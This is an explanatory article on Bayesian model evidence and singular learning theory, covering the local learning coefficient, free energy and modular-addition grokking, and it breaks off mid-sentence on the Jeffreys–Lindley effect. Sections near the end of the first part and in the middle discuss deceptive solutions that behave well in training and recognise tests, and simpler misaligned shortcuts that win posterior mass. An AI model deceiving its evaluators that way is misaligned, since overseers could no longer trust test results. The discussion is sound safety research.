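# What Bayesian model evidence can and cannot tell us about which algorithm a network learned

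## What model evidence is, and what it is asked about trained networks

Bayesian model evidence, or the marginal likelihood, is the probability that a statistical model gives to a set of data, averaged over all the values its parameters might take rather than calculated only at the values that fit best. Statisticians use it to choose between theories that fit the same observations. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Harold Jeffreys in 1939. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991) applied it to neural networks, to compare network designs and choose how heavily to penalise large weights.

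A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures the network's error on examples with known answers. Very different weights can reach the same low loss, and the resulting networks may behave differently on inputs outside the training set. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about AI safety on this fact. If two networks do equally well in training but work differently inside, good test results are weak assurance about either. Researchers have therefore asked more recently whether they can use model evidence to work out which way of computing the answers a network learned, when several fit the training data.

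### Likelihood, prior, posterior and evidence

Suppose a model *M* has parameters *w*. The likelihood, $p(D|w,M)$, is the probability of the data *D* if the parameters had the value *w*. The prior, $p(w|M)$, is a probability distribution over *w* that one fixes before seeing any data. The posterior, $p(w|D,M)$, is the distribution over *w* after the data have come in. By Bayes' theorem it equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the evidence, and the evidence is

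$$p(D|M) = \int p(D|w,M)\,p(w|M)\,dw.$$

Model evidence is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over parameters drawn at random from the prior. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, distinguishes two levels of inference. At the first, a statistician assumes a model and infers its parameters, and can ignore the evidence because it is a constant. At the second, the statistician uses the evidence to compare models. If two models have equal prior probability, the ratio of their evidences is the posterior odds between them.

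MacKay gives an example using the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number comes from adding a fixed whole number *n* to the last. A rival theory is that each comes from applying a cubic formula with fractional coefficients to the last. One such formula reproduces all four numbers, then continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. Suppose the starting number and *n* can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, with all values equally likely. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations yields the data, so the likelihood is 1 for that combination and 0 for the rest. The evidence for the adding theory is the average of these likelihoods, 1/10,201, or about 0.0001. The cubic theory has three fractions to set as well as the starting number, and under a comparable prior its evidence is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds in favour of adding are therefore about forty million to one, although both theories fit the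 data perfectly and were given equal prior probability. MacKay concedes that the exact figure depends on the ranges one assumes.

Numbers this small are awkward to work with, so researchers usually use the free energy, $F = -\log p(D|M)$, which is the negative logarithm of the evidence. Lower free energy means higher evidence. With natural logarithms, free energy is measured in nats, and MacKay's two theories differ by about 17.5 nats.

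### The Occam factor

The cubic theory loses because a model's probabilities must sum to one over all the data it could have produced, so a flexible model has to spread its probability over more possible datasets. *Bayesian model choice*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, illustrates this with dice. Someone picks either a ten-sided die or a million-sided one, with equal chances, and rolls a 5. On either die a 5 is as likely as any other number, but its probability is one in ten on the small die and one in a million on the large one, so the odds are 100,000 to one in favor of the small die.

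Lotfi and colleagues apply this to curve fitting. They compare two models of data that lie on a straight line. One is the line $w_1x$, and the other is the polynomial $w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_{100}x^{100}$. In both models, each coefficient has the same bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The polynomial can fit the data as well as the line can, by setting its 99 extra coefficients to zero. But a random draw from its prior almost never looks like a straight line, so its evidence is far lower.

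MacKay's approximation shows where the loss occurs. If a model has one parameter and the posterior has a single sharp peak, then

$$\text{evidence} \approx \text{best-fit likelihood} \times \frac{\sigma_{w|D}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\sigma_{w|D}$ is the width of the posterior and $\sigma_w$ the width of the prior. The fraction is the Occam factor. It is the share of the model's original possibilities that survives the data, and the more a parameter has to be finely tuned, the smaller it gets. With several parameters that the data constrain independently, the factors multiply. Suppose, to put a figure on the polynomial, that the data squeeze each of the 99 extra coefficients to half its prior width. The evidence then falls by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 69 nats, with no loss of fit at all.

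Real data would not constrain every coefficient equally. If the data don't constrain a coefficient at all, its posterior is as wide as its prior, so its Occam factor is 1 and it doesn't lower the evidence. Evidence therefore doesn't penalize a model simply for having more parameters. The Edinburgh notes describe a curve built from a million very narrow bumps, which usually has lower evidence than simpler models on well-behaved data. They attribute this to the narrowness of the bumps, since many broad ones do little harm. Similarly, only a few of a network's millions of weights may lower its evidence.

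### From whole models to regions of one network

For a neural network, the parameters *w* are the weights. The usual loss $\ell_n(w)$ is the average, over *n* training examples, of the negative log probability that the network gives to the right answer, so the likelihood of the whole training set is $\exp(-n\ell_n(w))$. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest an independent normal distribution for each weight as the prior $\varphi(w)$, by analogy with the random values from which training starts.

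The evidence for the network as a whole is an integral over the entire space *W* of possible weights. One can also integrate over less. For a region *U* of weight space, the local evidence is

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U \exp(-n\ell_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The posterior probability that the weights lie in *U* is that region's share of the total, $Z_n(U)/Z_n(W)$. When one compares *U* with another region *V*, the total cancels:

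$$\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} = \frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(V)}.$$

The posterior odds of two regions are the ratio of their local evidences, so the log odds are the difference between their local free energies, $-\log Z_n$.

An invented example shows how fit trades off against volume. Let *U* hold a millionth of the prior probability and *V* a millionth of a millionth, and let the loss be roughly constant within each. Suppose the weights in *V* fit the training set better by 5 nats in total. The better fit multiplies the odds for *V* by about 148, but the smaller volume divides them by a million, so the posterior odds favor *U* by roughly 6,700 to one. With enough further data of the same sort, the advantage in fit would grow until *V* became more probable.

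In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) state explicitly that the principle for ranking two models by fit and complexity applies equally to two regions of a single model. They call this internal model selection. Their formula differs slightly from the one above. They rescale the prior inside each region so that it integrates to one and carry the region's share of prior probability as a separate term, whereas Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues leave that share inside *Z*. Both methods give the same odds as long as the separate term is included.

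If non-overlapping regions cover the whole weight space, their local evidences add up to the evidence of the whole network. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the region with the lowest free energy supplies most of that sum, because the contribution of each other region shrinks exponentially as its free energy rises above the lowest.

The regions of interest are called solutions. A solution is a neighbourhood of a low-loss setting of the weights in which the network computes its outputs in one particular way. Its local evidence depends on its loss and on how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises. The local learning coefficient measures this room. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models with redundant parameters.

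### What "which algorithm" means

Much of the work on this subject uses one small task, addition modulo a prime number *p*. If *p* = 97, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to output their sum, wrapping around to 0 after 96, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97² = 9,409 possible pairs. The experimenter trains the network on some of them, say 4,704, and holds out the other 4,705. The network receives each number as a symbol that carries no information about the number's order or size.

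One algorithm for this task is a lookup table. It stores the answer to each training pair and returns anything at all for the rest. Another uses trigonometry. Choose a whole number *k* between 1 and 96, and for inputs *a* and *b* give every candidate answer *c* the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{97}\right).$$

The score is exactly 1 when *c* is the right answer and, because 97 is prime, less than 1 for every other candidate. A network can build this score from the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* taken separately, using the formula for the cosine of a sum. With a single *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one (the next-best score is 0.998 when *k* = 1), but adding the scores for several values of *k* widens the gap. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, cite earlier work in which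 researchers reverse-engineered a small network trained on modular arithmetic and found a circuit built from sines and cosines like these.

The lookup table and the trigonometric rule agree on all 4,704 training pairs. On the other 4,705, the rule is always right, while random guesses from the table would be right about one time in 97. The training set alone cannot decide between them, because it is consistent with 97⁴⁷⁰⁵ different ways of answering the remaining pairs, only one of which is addition. Asking which algorithm a network learned means asking what procedure its weights use to turn inputs into answers. In this example, the network's answers to unseen pairs reveal much about that procedure, but two different procedures could still give the same answer on every pair.

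Networks learn both kinds of solution, sometimes in a single run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on part of an operation table and tested them on the rest. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, which for nonzero numbers is subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers relabelled, and the training set held half the table. The network got nearly all its training answers right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump grokking.

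Whether and how soon a network groks depends on the task, the amount of training data and the training method. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network had only 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one per cent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Adding weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. On $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, their networks memorised the training data but never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from.

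The two solutions lie in the same weight space, and both have almost no training loss. Cullen and colleagues distinguish the question of which solution's region holds more posterior probability from the question of when training moves from one region to the other. Local evidence, by definition, concerns the first question.

### Three comparisons

People use evidence, or something close to it, to make three comparisons, which differ in their hypotheses and in what they count as data.

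The oldest comparison, which MacKay proposed in 1991, is between whole models. The hypotheses are network designs with their priors, such as a network with two layers against one with four, or a prior that favours small weights against one that does not. The data are examples of the task, which for modular addition are pairs of numbers with their sums. If the two-layer network has higher evidence, random weights drawn from its prior give the observed sums a higher probability on average than weights drawn from the four-layer network's prior. This doesn't show which solution a particular trained copy contains. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it doesn't even show which network will do better on new inputs after training.

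A comparison between solutions inside one network keeps the design and the prior fixed. The hypotheses are regions of weight space, such as those around a lookup table and around the trigonometric rule, and the data are still examples of the task. *Patterning* (2026) makes the strong claim that, among solutions of equal loss, the local learning coefficient "determines which algorithm the posterior favors". In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), the solutions are programs, each encoded as a point in parameter space, and the comparison is between the posterior mass near one code and the mass near another. These calculations use no outputs from trained networks. They describe where a Bayesian learner's probability would lie, but ordinary networks learn by gradient descent, a series of small downhill steps on the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the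 theory also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

The remaining comparison comes from psychology, where researchers fit models to recorded behaviour to probe the algorithms behind it (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*). When this method is applied to a network, the hypotheses are algorithms that a researcher has written down, and the data are the network's outputs. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, did this with language models that played repeated games against a computer opponent. In one game they fitted four strategies to the recorded choices, from one with no trial-by-trial learning to one that anticipates how a player's own moves will influence the opponent. They scored each strategy with a leave-one-out criterion, which estimates how well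 the strategy predicts choices left out of the fit. This criterion is related to model evidence and serves a similar purpose. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses a simpler test, comparing the predictions of a network trained on random sequences with those of four ideal predictors, two that memorise and two that generalise. In some conditions the network resembled both a memorising and a generalising predictor, because those two made similar predictions.

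Model evidence can favour different algorithms depending on whether the data are facts about the task or observations of the network. A network that has memorised its 4,704 sums and guesses on everything else will get about one of 100 unseen pairs right. As observations of the network, those answers overwhelmingly favour the lookup table, since the trigonometric rule would leave some 99 mistakes unexplained. The training sums are facts about the task, and both solutions fit them, but the local evidence computed from them may well be higher for the trigonometric region. These results don't conflict, because the local evidence describes where the posterior over weights would put its mass rather than what this network does.

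Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use both kinds of data in one analysis. They study transformers that learn in context, which means picking up a task from examples in the input. They compare a memorising predictor, which considers only the tasks that occurred in training, with a generalising one, which allows for any task from the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from. They write down the posterior odds of the two predictors given the training data, with a prior that penalises the predictor whose code and data take more space when compressed. The formula has three unknown constants, which they set by matching its predictions to the transformer's actual outputs. A good match supports the formula as a description of the network's behaviour, but because the formula contains no weights, it does not locate a region of weight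 space or measure that region's local evidence.

The same distinctions apply to honest and deceptive solutions, the pair that concerns AI safety researchers most. An honest solution behaves as its developers intend because that is its aim. A deceptive solution behaves the same way in training because doing so serves a different goal for now, and it would behave differently elsewhere. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a more general contrast, between a simple but misaligned solution in one region of weight space and a complex but aligned one in another, and write the posterior odds between them as a ratio of local evidences. This ratio compares solutions within one network, using only the training data. In modular addition, a researcher can check the result against the 4,705 held-out pairs. Researchers have no comparable set for honesty, and a deceptive model that recognised every test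 would produce outputs that fit the honest description just as well.

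## The view that evidence ranks the solutions inside one network

If a Bayesian learner should compare two solutions by the ratio of their local evidences, then ranking the solutions in a network requires calculating an integral for each. Nobody can do this exactly for a sizeable network, but Sumio Watanabe proved a result that makes the exact calculation unnecessary. With many training examples, the integral depends mainly on two numbers, the solution's loss and its local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and their colleagues at the University of Melbourne have built on this result. They argue that it gives a principled ranking of the different ways a network could compute its answers, and that it shows how a learner could settle on an unintended one even when the training data are faultless.

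### Why a parameter count cannot do the ranking

The usual large-sample approximation to model evidence is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. For a model with *d* parameters and best-fitting parameters $\hat w$, it puts the free energy at

$$F \approx n\ell_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n.$$

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, explain where the second term comes from. With enough data, nearly all of the evidence integral comes from parameters close to $\hat w$. In that neighbourhood a smooth prior is roughly constant and the loss is roughly quadratic, so one can replace the integral with a Gaussian one. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. With a single parameter *w*, measured from its best value, and a loss that rises as $\tfrac12 hw^2$, the integral is

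$$\int \exp\left(-\tfrac12 nhw^2\right)dw = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{nh}}.$$

When the posterior's width shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in every direction, each parameter adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the free energy, or about 4.6 nats when $n$ is 10,000. This penalty comes from MacKay's Occam factor.

The calculation only works if the loss curves upwards in every direction. With several parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, replaces *h*, and the Laplace approximation divides by the square root of its determinant. If the loss is flat to second order in even one direction, the determinant is zero and the approximation gives infinite evidence, which is absurd. The true penalty for such a direction depends on the loss's shape beyond second order. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds no penalty, like an unconstrained coefficient in curve fitting. If the loss rises as $w^4$,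 the integral shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, and the penalty is $\tfrac14\log n$, half the standard amount.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change of parameters changes the predictions to first order. Any other model is singular. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) classes neural networks as singular, along with any model that has layers or hidden variables. For example, ReLU units pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise, so doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network computing exactly the same function. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, interviewed in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), finds such redundancies rather boring because they are there whatever the network has learned. He is interested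 in other redundancies, which differ from one solution to another.

Drton and Plummer show by simulation how much the redundancy matters. Their model is a mixture of two bell curves whose three unknowns are the two means and the share of the data from each curve. They calculated its evidence, relative to the likelihood under the true distribution, on simulated datasets of $n$ = 50 to 100 points. When the data came from two curves, the log evidence fell by 1.49 for each unit of $\log n$, close to the 1.5 that BIC gives for three parameters. When the data came from a single curve, it fell by only 0.81, and singular learning theory gives 0.75. The model and prior were the same both times, but a mixture of two curves can describe a single curve in many ways. The means can coincide, which makes the shares arbitrary, or one share can be zero, which makes that curve's mean arbitrary.

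Solutions in one network all have the same *d*, so if BIC were valid for networks, its penalty would cancel in every comparison between them. Their evidence would then differ only through their loss and terms that don't grow with the amount of data, *n*. A complexity penalty that grows with *n* can distinguish between them only because the network is singular.

### The local learning coefficient

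Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the penalty by measuring volume. Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data, and let $w^*$ be a local minimum of it. Draw a small ball around $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights inside the ball whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L(w^*)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

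$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, the whole number *m* is its multiplicity, and *c* is a constant. A lower $\lambda$ means that more volume in weight space remains as the tolerance tightens. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ in terms of information. When $m=1$, halving an already small tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the number needed to specify the weights. In a regular model, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. In Murfet's simplest illustration, the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares. If the model has ten parameters but only eight appear in the sum, the other two are free and $\lambda$ is 8/2 = 4.

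Two example losses, each with two weights, show what the definition adds. The first is $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The weights whose loss is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and area $\pi\varepsilon$. So $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$, as a parameter count would suggest.

Now take $L = w_1^2w_2^2$, and for convenience let both weights run from −1 to 1. The loss is below $\varepsilon$ wherever $|w_1w_2| < \sqrt\varepsilon$. This region is a cross, with arms that lie along the two axes and narrow towards their ends. Its area is

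$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right) \approx 2\,\varepsilon^{1/2}(-\log\varepsilon),$$

so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. At a tolerance of one millionth, the disc has an area of about 0.000003 and the cross an area of about 0.03, some 10,000 times as much. If one tightens the tolerance by another factor of 100, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the cross by less than 8.

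At the centre of the cross, every second derivative is zero, so measuring complexity by the number of curved directions would wrongly give the solution there a complexity of zero. Either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both together raises it. Filan uses this fact, and the fact that the free directions vary from place to place, to explain why one can't simply remove the redundant parameters and go back to ordinary statistics.

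For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses a theorem from algebraic geometry. One can always find new coordinates $u$ in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor that behaves like $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and *m* is the number of coordinates that attain it. If there are several coordinate patches, $\lambda$ is the smallest value over all of them, and *m* is the largest count among the patches that attain that value.

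The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is already a product, with $k_1=k_2=1$ and $h_1=h_2=0$, so both coordinates give 1/2. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the substitution $w_1=u_1$, $w_2=u_1u_2$ turns the loss into $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$ and brings in a volume factor $|u_1|$, which gives (1+1)/2 = 1. Watanabe also works through a small neural network with three weights whose excess loss is $(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$. The network's $\lambda$ is 3/4, half of what its parameter count would give.

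Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters the LLC. Such a change can multiply $V(\varepsilon)$ by a factor that stays between two fixed positive numbers, but it can't change the exponent. This invariance is an advantage over many older measures of how flat a minimum is, which use the curvature of the loss. Curvature changes when one doubles a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones, although the network still computes the same function. The LLC still depends on the network's design and the distribution of the data, so one can ask for the LLC of a lookup table as a particular network encodes it, but not for the LLC of lookup tables in general.

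### The free energy formula

The link from volume to evidence is short. In the local evidence, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon$ carry a factor $\exp(-n\varepsilon)$. This factor is close to 1 while $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 once $\varepsilon$ is well above it. The local evidence is therefore roughly $\exp(-n\ell_n(w^*))$ times the volume $V(1/n)$. Putting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ into the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives

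$$F_n(U) = n\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where *U* is the region around $w^*$. The last symbol stands for a random remainder that doesn't grow with *n*. It absorbs the constant *c* and the prior probability near $w^*$. Watanabe proved the formula for a whole model, and Lau and colleagues carry it over to a single region.

For $w_1^2w_2^2$ with 10,000 examples, BIC gives a complexity penalty of 9.2 nats, while the singular formula gives 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 nats, ignoring the remainder.

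The formula assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution. It also assumes that the region is closed and bounded, that analytic functions (functions that equal their own power series) describe its boundary, and that the log-likelihood is analytic in the weights. The prior must be smooth and positive at $w^*$. No other weights in the region may have a lower expected loss than $w^*$, and none with an equal expected loss may have a lower LLC.

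A further condition, called relatively finite variance, has two parts. First, all the best weights in the region must give the same predictions. Second, the amount by which other weights do worse than $w^*$ must not vary too much from example to example, compared with its average. Both parts hold automatically if some weights in the region reproduce the true distribution exactly, as when researchers generate the training labels with a network of the same design. Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

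### WBIC and singular BIC

Even where these assumptions hold, one can't look up $\lambda$, because it depends on the unknown distribution that produced the data. Statisticians have found two ways around this problem for whole models.

Watanabe's solution is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. It replaces the integral with an average of the total training loss over a weakened posterior, in which one raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$ below 1:

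$$\text{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[n\ell_n(w)\right],\qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

Watanabe proves that exactly one power $\beta$ between 0 and 1 makes this average equal to the free energy, and that this power approaches $1/\log n$ as the data grow. The logarithm appears because weights sampled from the weakened posterior have a total excess loss of about $\lambda/\beta$ nats, which is $\lambda\log n$ when $\beta = 1/\log n$. One run of sampling is therefore enough to estimate the free energy, whereas the exact method needs a long sequence of runs at different powers.

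Watanabe tested WBIC on a linear model with six inputs and six outputs, whose two weight matrices have a product of limited rank. The true rank was 3, and WBIC selected it from the candidates 1 to 6 on all 100 simulated datasets of 500 examples. The largest candidate had 72 weights, so a penalty based on the raw count would be $36\log n$. The theoretical $\lambda$ for that candidate is 17, and Watanabe's estimates averaged 16.5. WBIC isn't always this accurate. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identifies a term that makes it overestimate the log evidence, and reports a smaller bias after correcting for it.

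Drton and Plummer's singular BIC uses theoretical values of $\lambda$ instead of sampling, but these values depend on the true rank. For a model of rank 3 with five outputs and three inputs, $\lambda$ is 15/2 if the true rank is 3 but 9/2 if it is 0, so the true rank must be known to calculate the penalty used in choosing a rank. Drton and Plummer therefore calculate an approximation to the evidence for each possible true rank and average them, weighting each rank by its own approximate evidence. This gives a set of equations with exactly one positive solution. The resulting penalty is never larger than BIC's, which corrects BIC's tendency to choose ranks that are too small. Robert and Rousseau (2016) object in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models* that the method requires $\lambda$ and *m* to have been worked out beforehand, which limits the problems it can handle.

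Both criteria compare whole models. For solutions inside one network, Lau and colleagues adapt WBIC to the region around a single solution and use it to estimate the LLC by sampling weights there.

### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

Consider a simple solution *s* and an accurate solution *a* in the same network. The simple one has the lower LLC and the accurate one has the lower loss. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the posterior log-odds of their regions:

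$$\log\frac{p_s}{p_a} = (\lambda_a-\lambda_s)\log n \;-\; n(\ell_s-\ell_a) \;+\; \text{lower-order terms}.$$

The advantage in simplicity grows with the logarithm of *n*, while the disadvantage in accuracy grows with *n* itself. If the lower-order terms cancel, the simple solution has the higher posterior probability as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_a-\lambda_s}{\ell_s-\ell_a}.$$

Suppose the simple solution has an LLC lower by 50 but loses 0.001 nats per example, which means it gives the right answer a probability about 0.1% lower on average. The right-hand side is then 50,000, and the crossover comes at about 670,000 examples.

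| Training examples | Gain from lower LLC (nats) | Cost of higher loss (nats) | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 10 | +451 |
| 50,000 | 541 | 50 | +491 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 100 | +476 |
| 600,000 | 665 | 600 | +65 |
| 670,000 | 671 | 670 | +1 |
| 700,000 | 673 | 700 | −27 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,000 | −309 |

Up to 50,000 examples, extra data strengthen the simple solution's lead. When the lead later reverses, the odds go from about 150 to one in favour of the simple solution to 150 to one against it within about 11,000 examples, less than 2 per cent of the total.

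The table also shows how far the terms that the calculation ignores could move the crossover. If they favoured the simple solution by 10 nats, the crossover would move by about 11,000 examples, which hardly matters, but 100 nats would move it to about 780,000.

When two solutions have the same loss, there is no crossover of this kind. The log-odds are $(\lambda_a-\lambda_s)\log n$ plus lower-order terms, so more data increasingly favors the solution with the lower LLC. With the 4,704 training pairs of the modular addition example, an LLC lower by only 5 would shift the log-odds by 42 nats toward the trigonometric rule.

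### Internal model selection

Chen and colleagues call this competition internal model selection, a term that highlights a difference between singular and regular models. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model narrows steadily around one point, while that of a singular model can move from one region to another, and the weights in the two regions may work in quite different ways. Murfet tells Filan that this is the main thing to know about the theory. A Bayesian learner with little data should hold a crude solution, then switch to a more complex and more accurate one when the data justify the added complexity.

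Murfet's sums of squares can illustrate the sequence. Suppose a network with ten weights has three local minima, near which the loss is a sum of eight, nine and ten squares, so the LLCs are 4, 4.5 and 5. Suppose also, with invented values, that the loss at the first minimum is 0.011 nats per example higher than at the third, and the loss at the second is 0.001 higher than at the third. If we ignore the lower-order terms, the region around the first minimum has the most posterior probability until about 280 examples, the second until about 4,200, and the third after that. With LLCs this close together, the neglected terms could easily shift these numbers or remove the middle stage. Murfet acknowledges that nobody knows all the lower-order terms, so it was reasonable to doubt whether such jumps would occur even in toy models until Murfet and colleagues looked for them in one and found them.

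The two leading terms only allow the preferred solution to change from simple to complex as $n$ grows. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, point out that this doesn't account for grokking, at least if the memorised solution is the more complex of the two and both fit the training data equally well. A Bayesian account of grokking then needs the lower-order terms. For example, if those terms favoured the memorising region by 20 nats and the generalising region had an LLC lower by 5, the generalising region would overtake once $\log n$ reached 4, at about 55 examples. So the full formula allows a switch in either direction, but explaining a switch from complex to simple requires terms that researchers understand much less well than the LLC.

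### A simpler but misaligned solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the crossover argument to AI safety. They imagine developers who describe the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and whose training data are so good that only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible expected loss. They argue that even this perfect specification is not enough, because a long and detailed specification probably leaves room for shortcuts, rules that are much simpler than the intended behaviour and agree with it on most training inputs. If a shortcut has a sufficiently lower LLC, its region can hold more posterior probability than the intended solution's at any realistic amount of data. The intended solution would overtake the shortcut with enough data, but in the example with 0.001 nats and an LLC difference of 50, half a million examples would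 not be enough.

For Bayesian learners, this follows from the free energy formula wherever its assumptions hold. How often it would happen depends on how much simpler the shortcut is and how much accuracy it loses, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues measure neither. They expect a large difference in simplicity because human values contain many contingent rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. That is plausible, but a rule that ignores many exceptions will also make more errors in training, which makes the crossover happen earlier.

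The argument applies to real networks only if the solutions gradient descent reaches change over training steps in roughly the way that the posterior changes as examples accumulate. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and calls the argument a proof of concept.

The shortcut in this argument makes some mistakes in training, so additional data count against it. A deceptive solution that behaved perfectly in training would have the same loss as the honest solution, so their ranking would depend on their LLCs and the lower-order terms. If the deceptive solution had the lower LLC, more training data of the same kind would increase its lead.

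## The view that evidence judges priors, not trained networks

Ranking solutions by free energy matters only if high evidence indicates something about the trained network. Lotfi and colleagues argue that for whole models it often doesn't. Evidence averages the likelihood over the prior, but people who train networks make predictions with the trained weights or a posterior, and want to know how well these will generalise to new examples from the same source. In slides for a conference talk, Lotfi and colleagues accept evidence as a way to choose between theories fixed in advance, but object that it "answers the wrong question" when one wants to know how well a trained model will generalise.

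The practice they criticise is common. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the usual reason for choosing the model with the highest evidence, which is that evidence trades fit off against complexity. The practice also has some experimental support. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), Immer and colleagues compared around 40 image classifiers on each of three datasets and found that those with higher evidence tended to be more accurate on test images.

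Lotfi and colleagues use the orbit of Mercury as an example of a proper use of evidence. In the early twentieth century, astronomers could explain its irregularities by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris, a change to Newton's law or general relativity. General relativity was compatible with very few other orbits, so it gave the observed one a higher probability than its rivals did. Astronomers were judging the theory as it stood before anyone looked at Mercury, whereas researchers judge a neural network after fitting it to data.

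### Evidence as a running score

By the product rule of probability, one can split the log evidence into a sum with one term for each example:

$$\log p(D|M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(D_i|D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M).$$

The first term scores the model's prediction of the first example from its prior alone, and the last scores its prediction of the final example after learning from all the others. Only the late terms score the kind of prediction a trained model makes, but the early terms count just as much.

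Suppose a model of addition modulo 97 has the form $a+b+c$, where *c* is a fixed whole number from 0 to 96 and every value is equally likely at first. The model gives the first training answer a probability of 1/97. That answer determines that *c* is 0, so the model gives every later answer a probability of 1. Its log evidence is −4.6 nats, all from the first example. A model with *c* set to 0 from the start would have 97 times the evidence but make exactly the same predictions from the second example on.

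The early terms can also reverse a ranking. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies. They compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one, giving every coefficient the same bell-shaped prior. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. That difference gives odds of about 65 billion to one in favour of a model that could not represent the true curve. On average over 200 orderings of the data, the larger model predicted the next point better once it had seen about 50 points, but its total score stayed lower until the 297th point.

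The larger model had lower evidence because its prior allowed high-frequency waves to be as strong as low-frequency ones, whereas Lotfi and colleagues had generated the data with coefficients that shrank as the frequency rose. When they put this shrinkage into the prior, the nine-frequency model matched the smaller model's evidence and kept its own good predictions. So high evidence and good generalisation can go together with a suitable prior, but people choosing between models are usually unsure which prior is suitable.

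### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

A very wide prior makes the problem extreme. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, credits Jeffreys with noticing this in 1939 and Dennis Lindley with making it famous in 1957.

Suppose a statistician has 100 observations with a known variance of 1 and an average of 0.25, and wants to know whether the true mean is zero. The alternative is that the mean has some other value, with a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of *t*. The ratio of the two evidences, called the Bayes factor, is

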